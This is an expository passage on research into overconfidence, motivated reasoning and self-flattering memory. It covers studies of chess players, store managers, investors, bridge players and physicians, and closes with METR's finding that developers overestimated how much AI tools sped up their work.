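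Punit Shah, Adam Harris and colleagues replied in 2016 that unbiased people could produce the same pattern. For example, a healthy woman might think that the average person has a 40% chance of some illness and that her own chance is half that, or 20%. When she learns that the average is really 30%, she sensibly lowers her own estimate to 15%. But the researchers compare 30% with her original 20%, count this as bad news, and conclude that she has resisted it. Sharot's group answered in 2017 that the bias remained after they had dealt with such problems, but the two sides have not settled the matter.

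Economists have tried to avoid these problems by giving people information of known reliability. Markus Mobius and colleagues had students take an intelligence test, then gave each several signals about whether they had scored in the top half. Each signal was right 75% of the time. A student who sees a 50% chance of being in the top half should raise that estimate to 75% after a good signal and lower it to 25% after a bad one. Students adjusted their estimates too little in both directions, and less after bad signals than after good ones.

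Other experiments of this kind have produced conflicting results. Alexander Coutts reported in 2019 that people revised beliefs about their own ability much as they revised beliefs about things unrelated to them, so wishful thinking could not explain their errors. In 2022, Christoph Drobner offered a possible explanation for the conflict. In his experiment, people favoured good news only when they did not expect to learn the truth later. If this is right, the bias should be worst for beliefs that nobody will ever check.

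Some researchers have made the stronger claim that correcting people can make them believe a falsehood more firmly. This claim comes mainly from a 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. Participants read a news story in which President Bush's words suggested that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some then read a correction describing an official report that had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who did not read it. This became known as the backfire effect.

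Later experiments have mostly failed to reproduce the backfire effect. In a study published in 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people. They chose issues likely to make people defensive, but on average the corrections moved beliefs towards the facts. They did find a backfire on the question about Iraq, but it disappeared when they simplified the wording. Nyhan wrote in 2021 that backfire effects are extremely rare, and that false beliefs last for other reasons, such as corrections fading over time and politicians and the media repeating the falsehoods.

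People may accept a correction without changing their other views much. Nyhan, Reifler, Porter and Wood corrected a misleading claim about crime from Donald Trump's 2016 convention speech. His supporters came to hold more accurate beliefs about crime but liked him as much as before.

### Why more information can make people surer without making them more accurate

People who already have an opinion may find more support for it in each new fact they learn. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp tested how this affects confidence. His 32 participants included eight experienced clinical psychologists, and most of the others were psychology students. They read the life story of a real man, known as Joseph Kidd, in four parts. After each part they answered the same 25 questions about Kidd's behaviour and attitudes, each with five possible answers, and estimated how likely each of their answers was to be right.

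| What they had read so far | Share of answers right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few basic facts about Kidd | 26% | 33% |
| His childhood as well | 23% | 39% |
| His school and college years as well | 28% | 46% |
| His army service and later life as well | 28% | 53% |

By the end, the participants thought they had answered about 13 of the 25 questions correctly. They had answered seven correctly, and guessing would have given five. The clinicians were no more accurate than the students. Participants also changed fewer answers at each stage, as if they had formed a picture of Kidd early on and fitted the later chapters to it.

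Oskamp used only one case, so if Kidd was unusual, the same surprising facts about him could have misled every participant. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) provides a broader test, pooling 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians. More confident judgments were more often accurate, but the correlation was only 0.15, so a clinician's confidence is weak evidence that she is right.

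Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suggested that people become overconfident because they think of reasons for their answer and neglect reasons against it. They had 68 people answer ten two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, in the usual way. For ten more questions, the same people first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer.

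| | Usual way | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share right | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Overconfidence fell by more than two-thirds. Most of the fall came from getting more questions right, since average confidence dropped by only 2.3 points.

In a second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote down one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, presumably because people already think of those. Among people who wrote a contrary reason, overconfidence fell from 7.4 points to 5.2, which could easily be chance. Their calibration improved significantly on a finer measure, the average squared gap between confidence and hit rate at each level of confidence. Koriat and colleagues left out 11 of the 66 people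 in this group because they had written mostly or only supporting reasons despite the instructions. The remedy might look weaker if the analysis included these people, who found it hardest to follow.

### Considering the opposite

In 1984 Charles Lord and Mark Lepper, two of the researchers behind the death-penalty experiment, repeated it with Elizabeth Preston to see whether instructions could remove the bias. Participants asked to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, were as biased as those who received no such instruction. The researchers asked others to consider at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if the same method had produced the opposite result. These participants did not favour the study that agreed with them, and the opinions of supporters and opponents did not move further apart.

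The request to be fair probably failed because people already thought they were being fair. The other instruction gave them something specific to do. It also helped in a second experiment, where participants had to find out whether a stranger was an extravert. Those who had thought about the opposite type of person chose a more balanced set of questions. Some training courses teach premortems, which use the same idea by having people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why.

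Considering the opposite works a little differently when the evidence is one's own experience, because there is no published method to judge. Becher could ask what he would remember if the moon made no difference. He would still remember plenty of crowded full-moon nights, so those memories are no reason to prefer his belief to the alternative.

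## Experiments on why people remember too few of their own errors

People usually have to rely on memory to judge how often they have been wrong. Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remember mistakes they made a few minutes earlier in *I would not have done that*. They had 300 people play a game on a six-by-six grid, trying to uncover hidden black squares while touching as few white ones as possible. After four rounds, the researchers showed players where the black squares in the first round had been and asked them to repeat their guesses from that round, including the wrong ones. Players could earn up to $2 for accuracy.

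Players touched an average of 13.78 white squares in the first round but only 8.61 when they repeated it, typically just over two minutes after it ended. They might have skipped some guesses to finish sooner, so the researchers asked another 49 people simply to say how many white squares they had touched. Their answers averaged 7.29, while the true average was 12.49.

This result alone does not show that people forget mistakes more easily than successes. Playing well meant making fewer moves, so a player who forgot a third of all her moves, right and wrong alike, would also seem to have played better than she did.

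A second experiment used a game in which good and bad players made the same number of moves. In each of 60 rounds, a hundred people each chose one of three boxes. One box held gems, which were worth points, and the other two held worthless stones. After each choice, players saw what was in all three. They then went through the same 60 sets of boxes and earned points for repeating their original choices. A player who had forgotten a choice and picked at random would match it a third of the time, whether it had been right or wrong. Players repeated 70% of their right choices but only 63% of their wrong ones.

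Players who were unsure might have knowingly claimed the winning box. A third experiment, with another 100 people, tested this by showing the box that had held the gems in green during the memory test. If players were deliberately flattering themselves, the gap should have widened, but it stayed at seven points (69% against 62%).

These players also rated how sure they were of each memory. Their ratings averaged 61 for correct memories and 47 for incorrect ones, so their confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. But among correct memories, the average was 64 when the player had chosen right and only 59 when the player had chosen wrong. Someone who disregards the memories she is unsure of will therefore disregard too many of her mistakes.

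People had some insight into the problem. In the grid game, 60% of players realised they had touched fewer white squares when they repeated the round. Another 18% thought they had touched the same number, but had touched about five fewer. The rest thought they had touched more, but on average they had touched the same number.

### Mistakes people never notice

People cannot remember errors they never found out about, such as rejecting an applicant who would have done the job well. Players in the two games saw every result immediately, so missing feedback cannot explain what they forgot.

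People may also learn less from feedback that they were wrong. In 2019 Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach gave people questions with two possible answers, so hearing "wrong" identified the right answer just as clearly as hearing "right" did. People still learned less from hearing "wrong". In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) found that this effect disappeared when people stood to lose money for errors instead of gaining it for right answers, and also when the researchers gave them corrective feedback. Many real mistakes also lead to losses, so people may ignore them less often than the original experiments suggest.

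Researchers can separate inattention from forgetting by asking some people immediately what happened and others after a delay. Gödker, Jiao and Smeets did this in *Investor Memory* (2024) with people who chose between two investments and then watched a series of gains and losses. A week later, those who had chosen a risky stock remembered 23% more gains and 10% fewer losses than had occurred. People who answered immediately did not show this bias, so the others had probably noticed their losses at the time. The false memories also affected what people did next, as 54% kept their money in the stock when the results favoured switching.

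### Filling gaps with present knowledge

When people cannot remember what they did, they may work out what they must have done. Sawa and colleagues found signs of this in the mistakes players made when trying to repeat their earlier choices among three boxes. For each player, one of the three positions never held gems, which the player could gradually learn to avoid. On some trials, players had chosen the box with the gems but later forgot this and picked one of the other two. If they had been guessing, they would have picked the box in the bad position half the time. They picked it only about 40% of the time, as if they had always known that position was bad.

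Each box also showed the number of gems or stones inside, so it made sense to prefer high numbers. When players misremembered a choice, they picked the higher-numbered of the two remaining boxes about 65% of the time. Both patterns suggest that players were asking themselves what they would sensibly have done.

However, another of the researchers' predictions failed. In the grid game, half the players could learn from the later rounds that the boards were symmetrical. If people rebuild the past from what they know now, these players should have remembered fewer first-round mistakes than the others, but there was no significant difference between the groups.

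Knowing how things turned out can distort memory in a similar way. In hindsight bias, people who know an outcome remember or judge it as more foreseeable than it was. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then say how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Asking other people to answer as if they did not know the outcome did little to remove the bias.

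Few students could have had any pride at stake in the Gurkha war, so hindsight bias does not require a wish to look clever. In another study from 1975, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. This can erase errors from memory. If a woman gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning and, after he wins, remembers saying 60%, she remembers making a forecast but not that it was wrong.

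### Protecting one's self-image

Motivated memory is selective or distorted recall that protects a belief a person wants to hold. To show that it exists, researchers have to rule out other reasons why good news might be easier to remember.

Sedikides, Green and colleagues review experiments on how people remember criticism in *Mnemic Neglect*. In the original experiment, participants took a bogus personality test and then read 32 statements about how they would behave, such as "You would make fun of others because of their looks". Other participants read the same statements about a stranger called Chris. After a short geography task, everyone unexpectedly had to write down as many statements as they could remember. People recalled fewer of the serious faults when the statements were about themselves than when they were about Chris. The researchers call this mnemic neglect. They found no such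 difference for minor faults, such as complaining.

One objection is that people may remember Chris's faults unusually well because it is useful to know whom to avoid. Another is that people may struggle to take in an accusation that doesn't fit what they know about themselves. A later experiment helps answer both objections because it changed how threatening the statements were without changing their wording. When the researchers said that such traits never change, people recalled 18% of the serious faults attributed to them and 32% of those attributed to Chris. When the researchers said that the traits change easily, people recalled 26% of the faults attributed to them and still 32% of those attributed to Chris.

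Mnemic neglect disappears when people only have to recognise statements they have seen, so the memories are still there but do not come to mind. In one study, Black students recalled 15% of the serious faults attributed to themselves and 25% of those attributed to another person, Chris, while White students recalled 31% and 29%. The researchers had predicted this difference, reasoning that Black students face more prejudice and so have more reason to guard against criticism. Even so, the White students' results suggest that the effect is far from universal.

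In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) studied how people remember real feedback. Participants took an intelligence test, and a computer ranked them in groups of ten. They then learned whether they had beaten each of three randomly chosen members of their group. Someone who came fifth had about a 60% chance of hearing that she had beaten at least two of the three, and otherwise got mostly bad news. Zimmermann could therefore compare people of equal ability who got different news by luck. Good news had a lasting effect on people's beliefs about their rank, but the effect of bad news faded within a month.

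A simpler explanation is that people in a good mood find pleasant things easier to remember, whether or not they want to think well of themselves. Prati and Saucet (2025), in *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?*, tested this by repeating Zimmermann's experiment with 294 people in Lyon. Before asking them to recall their feedback, the researchers showed them film clips chosen to improve their mood, worsen it or leave it alone. They also surveyed 753 Americans, who recalled their feedback after about ten days, and divided them by their usual mood. These are the shares who remembered their feedback exactly:

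| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon, neutral film | 89% | 75% |
| Lyon, cheerful film | 82% | 71% |
| Lyon, upsetting film | 88% | 77% |
| United States, better mood | 72% | 65% |
| United States, worse mood | 74% | 63% |

People in a bad mood did not remember bad news better, as they should have if mood were the explanation. Some of the five gaps are individually small enough to be chance, although all are in the same direction. The gap with the neutral film was less than half as large as the gap in Zimmermann's main recall experiment. Ordinary low mood is also different from depression. Prati and Saucet cite earlier reviews in which clinically depressed people remembered negative information better than positive.

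Another possibility is that people fill gaps in memory with what they normally do. *Motivated Memory in Economics* (Amelio and Zimmermann, 2023) reviews experiments by Ryan Carlson and colleagues that help to separate this explanation from self-protection. Participants said how much it would be fair to give an anonymous partner, divided money with five partners, and soon afterwards tried to recall how much they had given. Those who had given less than they thought fair remembered giving more than they had. If participants were simply assuming that they had been fair, those who had given more than they thought fair should have remembered giving less than they had, but they did not.

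Carlson and colleagues then made a new group give the same amounts as earlier participants, and told them they were not responsible for the choices. The bias disappeared, which suggests that it depends on feeling responsible. Similarly, Gödker and colleagues found that people remembered too many gains from a stock they had chosen themselves, but not from one they had received at random.

The evidence for a related claim, that people forget their own dishonesty, is much weaker. In 2016 Maryam Kouchaki and Francesca Gino reported that memories of unethical acts become less clear over time. Other psychologists repeated the only study in that paper that measured accuracy, and found no evidence that people remembered imagined misdeeds less accurately. Data Colada, a blog whose writers check published data, has since alleged fraud in four of Gino's other papers, which she denies. The allegations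 do not show a problem with the 2016 data, but together with the failed replication they are a good reason not to rely on the paper.

*Lessons for Future Research* (2018) describes two experiments that failed to reproduce an earlier link between people's desire for achievement and distortions in their memories of their own lives.

Amelio and Zimmermann conclude that motivated memory appears in many settings but depends heavily on circumstances. In several experiments, people remembered good and bad news about equally well when researchers offered them much more money for accurate recall, or told them in advance that they would have to recall the news. A reward offered at the time of recall cannot bring back lost information, so much of the bad news must still have been in memory.

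### Why forgetting bad news might be useful

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) present a model in which a sensible person might avoid remembering bad news because confidence helps people begin difficult tasks they would otherwise put off.

Half of the students in a class get a bad mark in a practice exam in March. Students who revise have a 40% chance of passing the real exam in June if they got a bad mark, and an 80% chance if they didn't. Passing is worth 100 points to each student, and the effort of revising takes away 30 points. In March, even a student with a bad mark wants to revise, because a 40% chance of 100 points is worth 40 points, which is more than the 30 lost to effort.

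In May, the effort is immediate and the reward comes later, so she gives the reward only half its weight. She will then revise only if she thinks her chance of passing is above 60%. If she remembers the bad mark, she will give up. She therefore has a reason in March to throw the paper away and think about something else.

She also knows that she tends to do this. Suppose that students forget half of their bad marks. Out of 100 students, 50 never had a bad mark and 25 had one but forgot it, so 75 remember nothing bad. A student who remembers nothing bad should conclude that there is a two-thirds chance that she never had a bad mark. Her estimate of her chance of passing is then

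2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 40% = 67%

This is enough to make her revise. But forgetting can also do harm. If a bad mark meant only a 25% chance of passing, revision would not be worthwhile, because the effort would take away 30 points and the average gain would be 25. A student who forgot the mark would still put her chance at about 62% and waste weeks revising.

Forgetting does not make these students overconfident on average. Seventy-five believe they have a 67% chance and 25 believe they have a 40% chance, which averages 60%, the true figure. The 25 forgetful students are too confident, but the 50 who never had a bad mark are not confident enough. Overconfidence on average requires something more, such as people failing to allow for their own forgetting. If all 75 assumed they had never had a bad mark because they remembered none, they would each expect an 80% chance, and the class average would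 rise to 70%.

### Going over successes more often

*Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases* (Conlon, 2024) shows that people fail to allow for what they have forgotten, and that they can forget failures without trying to. People like to talk and think about their successes, and each time they do, those successes become easier to remember.

Conlon asked people to list school and college courses in which they had done well or badly, fixing the number of each in advance. Each person then discussed three of the courses with a chatbot. A random half discussed only successes and the rest discussed only failures. A week later, people remembered 72% of the courses they had discussed and 46% of the others. They also estimated what share of their original list had been successes:

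| | Discussed successes | Discussed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Successes as a share of the courses they recalled | 62.7% | 41.8% |
| Their estimate for the whole list | 61.8% | 45.3% |

All the participants knew that the conversations had covered only one kind of course, and they were paid for accurate estimates. Their estimates still stayed close to what they happened to remember.

When Conlon let people choose what to discuss, 45% asked for successes only and 10% for failures only. Many said they enjoyed thinking about times they had done well. Conlon had warned half of them that they would later be paid for an accurate estimate. Only 3% of this group mentioned any effect on their memory or beliefs, and the warning did not change what people chose.

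If people benefit from flattering memories, as Bénabou and Tirole suggest, showing someone her true record may harm her. Conlon's explanation implies that the record will help her, because she enjoys reliving her successes and doesn't realise what this does to her memory. Conlon also points out that people who are paid to remember accurately may do better because they search their memories harder, so their improvement doesn't prove that they had chosen to forget.

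Rehearsal cannot explain why people forget some mistakes within two minutes, but it could matter a great deal over a career. In Conlon's model, people view past events more favorably as time passes because they have had more time to rehearse the good parts. Rehearsal can also keep failures in memory. For example, a surgeon whose colleagues discuss every death at a weekly meeting will be reminded of her failures.

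Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. In *The Interaction of Memory Imperfections*, Maier and Quint (2025) had people trade in simulated markets, where some profited when prices rose and others when they fell. Three days later, people tended to remember the price movements that had been good for them. In some markets, every rise came with the same story and picture, and every fall with a different story and picture, so a new movement reminded people of earlier ones like it. These reminders strengthened the self-serving bias, but only when people put little effort into remembering. Faulty recall and errors in weighing the recalled evidence distorted people's beliefs by about the same amount.

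### Investors who looked up their trades

Suppose a trader has made 50 winning trades and 50 losing ones, and she remembers 80% of the wins but only 50% of the losses. She then remembers 40 wins and 25 losses, so she thinks she wins about 62% of the time, even though she made up no trades and counted correctly.

Walters and Fernbach (2021), in *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, compared real investors' memories with their account statements. In their first study, 411 Americans recalled the returns on the two investments that had affected their portfolios most in 2019, then looked up the real figures. In the second, 144 investors did the same for up to ten trades from the first half of 2020. The average returns were:

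| | From memory | From statements |
|---|---|---|
| Most important investment, 2019 | 44.1% | 39.8% |
| Second most important investment, 2019 | 40.6% | 33.5% |
| Up to ten most important trades, 2020 | 29.6% | 21.6% |

The investors in the first study expected to beat the market by 13 percentage points over the next year. As a group they overplaced themselves, since the average investor cannot beat the average. Those with more flattering memories were more overconfident and traded more often. An investor whose memory bias was one standard deviation above average would typically expect to beat the market by 21 points.

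With only two investments per person, Walters and Fernbach could not tell whether people had forgotten their losses or remembered their returns as better than they were. In the second study, which used longer lists, investors did both. They forgot 39.7% of their losing trades but only 29.9% of their winning ones. For trades that appeared on both lists, they remembered an average return of 30.6%, while the actual average on their statements was 27.0%. Both errors predicted overconfidence, but investors who made one were not clearly more likely to make the other.

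The forgetting was milder than in the invented example. If the trader with 50 wins and 50 losses forgot them at the investors' rates, she would remember about 35 wins and 30 losses, a success rate of 54%. But she would also remember her profits as larger than they were.

These two studies cannot show that biased memory causes overconfidence, because someone who likes to boast may exaggerate both past returns and future ones. For a third study, Walters and Fernbach recruited 366 investors through online forums and divided them at random. One group looked up the returns on the two stocks that had affected their portfolios most in 2018. The other group looked up only which sectors they had invested in. Both then answered the same questions:

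| | Looked up returns | Looked up sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Total return they remembered for 2018 | 11.0% | 15.8% |
| Expected lead over the market next year | 5.8 points | 9.2 points |
| Trades they wanted to make each month | 13.2 | 16.4 |

Participants had a financial incentive when answering the question about trades, since they had a chance of receiving $500 to invest and each trade they asked for would cost them $1. Looking up past returns reduced overconfidence by more than a third and made people less eager to trade, but they still expected to beat the market by almost six points.

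Walters and Fernbach measured these effects immediately, so their results do not show how long the improvement lasts. They also acknowledge that seeing the real figures may have worked by hurting people's pride rather than by correcting their memories. The paper gives the same average age and the same share of women (26.4%) for the second and third studies. That percentage is possible with the second study's 144 participants but not with the third's 366, so the repetition is probably a copying error in the description of the third.

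Biased memory may help explain why people stay overconfident in jobs with regular feedback, as with store managers who remember their past rankings as better than they were. But as Walters and Fernbach point out, memories of past performance are unlikely to explain why people are too sure of trivia answers or give too narrow a range when estimating a number.

### The bias blind spot

People who learn about these errors tend to think they apply mainly to others. In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the bias blind spot. They found that people rated themselves as less prone than others to a range of biases, including taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. In one study, they asked students to compare themselves with their classmates, then explained that most people rate themselves too favourably in such comparisons. Only about a quarter of the students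 who had rated themselves above average accepted that their ratings might be too high.

Some of those students were no doubt right, because some people are better than average, so Pronin and colleagues' results show a bias in the group but not which members have it. Intelligence does not seem to protect people from this bias. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that people who did better on tests of thinking ability had blind spots at least as large as other people's.

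Pronin's explanation is that people judge others by what they do but judge themselves by looking inward. A manager can see that a colleague always hires people from his old university. When she asks herself whether she has favourites too, she remembers trying to be fair at each interview. Her memory may be accurate, but a person can be biased without feeling biased, so she would have to look at whom she hired to find out.

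## Field studies of people with long experience and regular feedback

Tournament chess players can judge their skill from a public rating instead of relying on memory. Chess organisations update each player's rating after every tournament, and the ratings predict results well. Hogarth would call this a kind environment, so if good feedback cures overconfidence, these players should show very little of it.

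### Chess players who know their ratings

In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,388 rated chess players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years. According to Young (2025), players first gave their official rating, then the rating they thought would reflect their true current ability. Most knew their official rating, but on average, players rated their ability 89 points higher. About 29% thought their rating was accurate and 14% thought it was too high, leaving 57% who thought it was too low. The weakest players overestimated themselves most, and the top players were well calibrated.

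Chess ratings use a system devised by Arpad Elo. The gap between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's expected score per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A rating gap of zero gives an expected score of 0.5, and a gap of 89 points gives about 0.63. A player who was actually 89 points better than her rating would beat an opponent with the same rating by about 6¼ to 3¾ over ten games. In the APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, Heck said he "would not feel good" about facing someone 89 points above him.

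Players also predicted the results of imaginary ten-game matches. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments* reports that players with average ratings expected to win six games out of ten against someone with the same rating. Two such players cannot both be right about a match against each other. Even if everyone's chess rating were 89 points too low, players with equal ratings would still be equally good.

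A better objection is that ratings lag behind improving players. Levanzov (2026), in *The origin and accuracy of ELO rating*, discusses underrated juniors as one case where ratings don't reflect true strength. If the survey attracted keen players who were improving faster than their rivals, many of them could have been right that their ratings should be higher.

Such a player could stay underrated for more than 50 games. In one common version of the system, a rating changes after each game by 20 times the difference between the actual and the expected score. Suppose a woman is 89 points stronger than her rating and always plays people whose rating equals her own. At first she averages 0.63 per game against an expected score of 0.5, so she gains about 2.5 rating points a game. Her gains shrink as her rating rises and her opponents get stronger. On average, she closes half of the gap in about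 24 games, and her rating is still 21 points too low after 50.

A year of regular play should therefore show whether players were underrated. Heck and colleagues found that after a year, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed (Young says about 8%). This is a demanding test, because the woman in the example would usually still be short of her claimed rating after 50 games, even though she was right about her strength, and someone who played only ten games would be much further short. But Young adds that the researchers checked ratings after six and twelve months and found no evidence that the players had been better than their original ratings. Overconfidence also appeared in every demographic group in the study, so improving juniors cannot explain all of it.

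Players evidently remain quite overconfident even after years of accurate ratings. The ratings may have reduced their overconfidence somewhat, but the study can't show whether they did because it had no comparison group of people who had played for 19 years without ratings.

### Store managers competing for a bonus

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied about 230 managers at a chain of food and drink stores, each in charge of a shop with around 14 employees. Every quarter, the company ranks its managers on profits, sales growth, a rating from an undercover shopper and an evaluation by a regional manager. The profit measure accounts for the store's location and other advantages. A manager's rank determines her bonus, which is typically about 36% of basic pay for the top fifth of managers and 13% for the bottom fifth. Every manager receives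 the complete ranking and discusses her results with a superior.

In late 2015, the researchers asked managers to predict which fifth of that quarter's ranking they would finish in, and offered about $22 for a correct answer. A third of the managers predicted the top fifth, and about a tenth predicted the bottom fifth. In the end, 47% did worse than they had predicted and 17% did better.

These figures alone do not prove that the managers were biased. As Benoît and Dubra showed with their drivers, large numbers of rational people can rate themselves highly when they have limited information. Huffman and colleagues applied a statistical test based on this reasoning and could not rule out that the managers were rational. To tell whether the managers were biased, they needed to know what each one had good reason to expect.

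Using company records going back to 2008, Huffman and colleagues built a formula that calculated a manager's chance of finishing in each fifth from her results in eight earlier quarters. They treated the most likely fifth as the prediction she should have made. Only 77 managers had a long enough record. As a simpler check, the researchers also compared each manager's predictions with the fifth in which she had finished most often.

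| Compared with | Manager's prediction was too high | The same | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual result that quarter | 47% | 35% | 17% |
| The formula based on eight past quarters | 48% | 31% | 21% |
| Her most frequent past result | 43% | 32% | 25% |

The formula is imperfect, so even a sensible manager would sometimes disagree with it, but her predictions should be above the formula's about as often as below. The managers' predictions were too high more than twice as often as too low.

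Managers learn slowly from experience partly because the rankings are noisy. A manager who finished in the top fifth in one quarter had only a 43% chance of doing so in the next. Still, someone with several years of rankings should predict better than a newcomer. But managers with less than two years of experience named the right fifth 35.7% of the time, and those with more experience did so 35.2% of the time.

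The researchers also asked managers to recall their exact rank from the second quarter of 2015, which they had learned roughly two months earlier. An answer within ten places of the truth earned $1.50. Of those who answered, 56% remembered a rank more than ten places too good, and 24% remembered one that was too bad. The average error was more than 30 places in the manager's favour.

Managers at the top remembered their rank well. Weak managers' memories would look flattering even if their errors were random, because someone who came last cannot remember doing worse. But most errors in the middle of the ranking were also flattering, and random errors there should go both ways.

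Managers with overly positive memories of their performance were more likely to be overconfident about their next ranking. Those who remembered a better second quarter also predicted a better fourth quarter, even after Huffman and colleagues controlled for their actual results. Actual second-quarter performance was more weakly linked to the predictions, and that link could have been due to chance. We would expect this pattern if managers based their predictions on what they remembered.

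The link between managers' remembered and predicted ranks would also appear if memory had no influence on the forecasts. A manager who likes to think well of herself might inflate both ranks. Her confidence might also shape her memory. If she has forgotten her rank but believes she is one of the best managers in the company, she may infer that she came about twentieth. Huffman and colleagues measured memory and confidence in the same session and changed neither, so they cannot separate these explanations. The experiment in which investors looked up their past returns is better evidence that memory affects confidence, because the researchers randomly chose who would see the real figures.

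Huffman and colleagues showed that the managers' memory errors were large enough to matter. They simulated managers who revised their beliefs sensibly, and gave some of them the same kinds of memory error as the real managers. Measured against a model with perfect memory, 33% of the simulated managers were overconfident and 17% were underconfident, compared with 44% and 25% of the real managers. The researchers gave each simulated manager whichever type of memory best fitted the real manager's prediction, which made a good match easier to achieve. But even versions without this flexibility fitted better than models with perfect memory.

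Overconfident managers performed no worse overall than other managers in the first half of 2016. They tended to make higher profits but get lower customer service scores. They also hired fewer assistant managers than the company recommended, which could explain both results, since a smaller staff costs less and serves customers less well. In a separate task, they were more willing to pay for the right to choose which puzzle a worker would solve, although the two puzzles were equally hard and the worker could have chosen for himself.

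This result does not show that overconfidence is harmless, because the sample was small for a study of performance and the overconfident managers may have differed in other ways. For example, people who tend to put off hard work may have the most need to believe in themselves, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model. Confidence could then be helping them, even if they do no better than anyone else. It could equally be hurting some managers who would otherwise have done very well.

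### Weather forecasters, bridge players and doctors

Some people with long experience are well calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded in their review that weather forecasters, who usually had several years of practice stating probabilities, were "quite well calibrated", while people in other studies generally were not. But the earlier forecasters whose work Brier checked in 1950 overstated the chance of rain, although they too could see every day whether it had rained. Brier's sample was small and meteorology has since improved, but the contrast suggests that seeing the outcomes is not enough to make someone well calibrated.

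In bridge, a pair of players commits to winning a certain number of tricks, known as the contract, and finds out within minutes whether it has succeeded. In 1987 Gideon Keren reported that experts who estimated their chances of making contracts were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident.

Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, followed players at a local bridge club for two months. The players predicted their results before each session and afterwards learned how accurate their predictions had been. They knew how good they were compared with the other players and remembered their past results without bias. They still predicted scores that were too high, especially the weaker players, and remained overconfident despite the feedback.

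The store managers and the bridge players both made overconfident predictions, but only the managers remembered their past results as better than they were. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stay overconfident because they forget their failures. Simons suggests that people can know exactly how they usually do and still expect to "do better this time". A player who correctly remembers averaging 48% might predict 53% because she has been practising or has a new partner. Simons, who also worked on the chess study, cites a similar finding that football fans stayed overconfident about their favourite team's chances although they saw it win or lose every week.

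In 2013 Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave physicians easier and harder written cases to diagnose. The physicians got far fewer of the harder cases right but were only slightly less confident about them. Someone who relied on a doctor's confidence to decide when to get a second opinion would therefore miss many of the cases that most needed one.

*Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* tested whether feedback would help doctors in training judge their own accuracy. Sixty-nine residents diagnosed 12 cases, and 34 of them received feedback on their performance. The residents' average confidence was 5.2 for the 473 wrong diagnoses and 6.2 for the 341 right ones, so they had some ability to tell when they were right. On average they were overconfident, and feedback did not significantly improve their calibration. In a further analysis, the residents who received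 feedback were less confident than the others about their correct diagnoses. If feedback just makes people less confident in all their judgments, they will doubt some of the good ones too.

Part of the difference may be that, as Hogarth pointed out, weather forecasters soon see the outcome and doctors often do not. Forecasters also give a number that anyone can check, and nothing they do affects the weather. A doctor may write "probably viral" without saying how probable that is, and a patient who recovers may still have had a bacterial illness that went away by itself. Political experts, too, can often make forecasts that are too vague to score.

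The bridge club players and the football fans also got clear, quick feedback, so feedback cannot fully explain why some groups were better calibrated than others. The players and fans were predicting their own success or that of a team they loved, whereas few weather forecasters care whether it rains. But Keren's experts had a stake in their contracts and were still calibrated. They may have done well because they were more skilled than the club players, or because a player's cards give her better clues about one contract than about her results for a whole evening. The groups differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference matters most.

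### Software developers and AI tools

Even people who do the same kind of work every day can be wrong about what makes them faster. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 16 experienced software developers. They worked on 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they already knew well. Before starting, the developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI tools. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI.

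The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but after the study they thought it had cut their working time by about 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, rather than the 80 their estimate implied.

A developer who uses AI on a task cannot see how long it would have taken without it. She may notice the code that the tool wrote in seconds and pay less attention to the time she spent checking it. METR made the comparison possible by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI. Economists and machine-learning experts who made predictions for METR expected AI to save even more time than the developers did, so the developers' mistake had little to do with vanity.

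The 19% figure applies to the tools of early 2025, not today's. METR (2026) began a new trial with a larger group in August 2025, but judged the results unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the tools look less useful than they were. For example, suppose that AI halves the working time of 40 developers out of 100 and makes no difference to the other 60. The average saving is 20%. If 30 of the 40 who benefit refuse to join, the average saving among the remaining 70 is about 7%.

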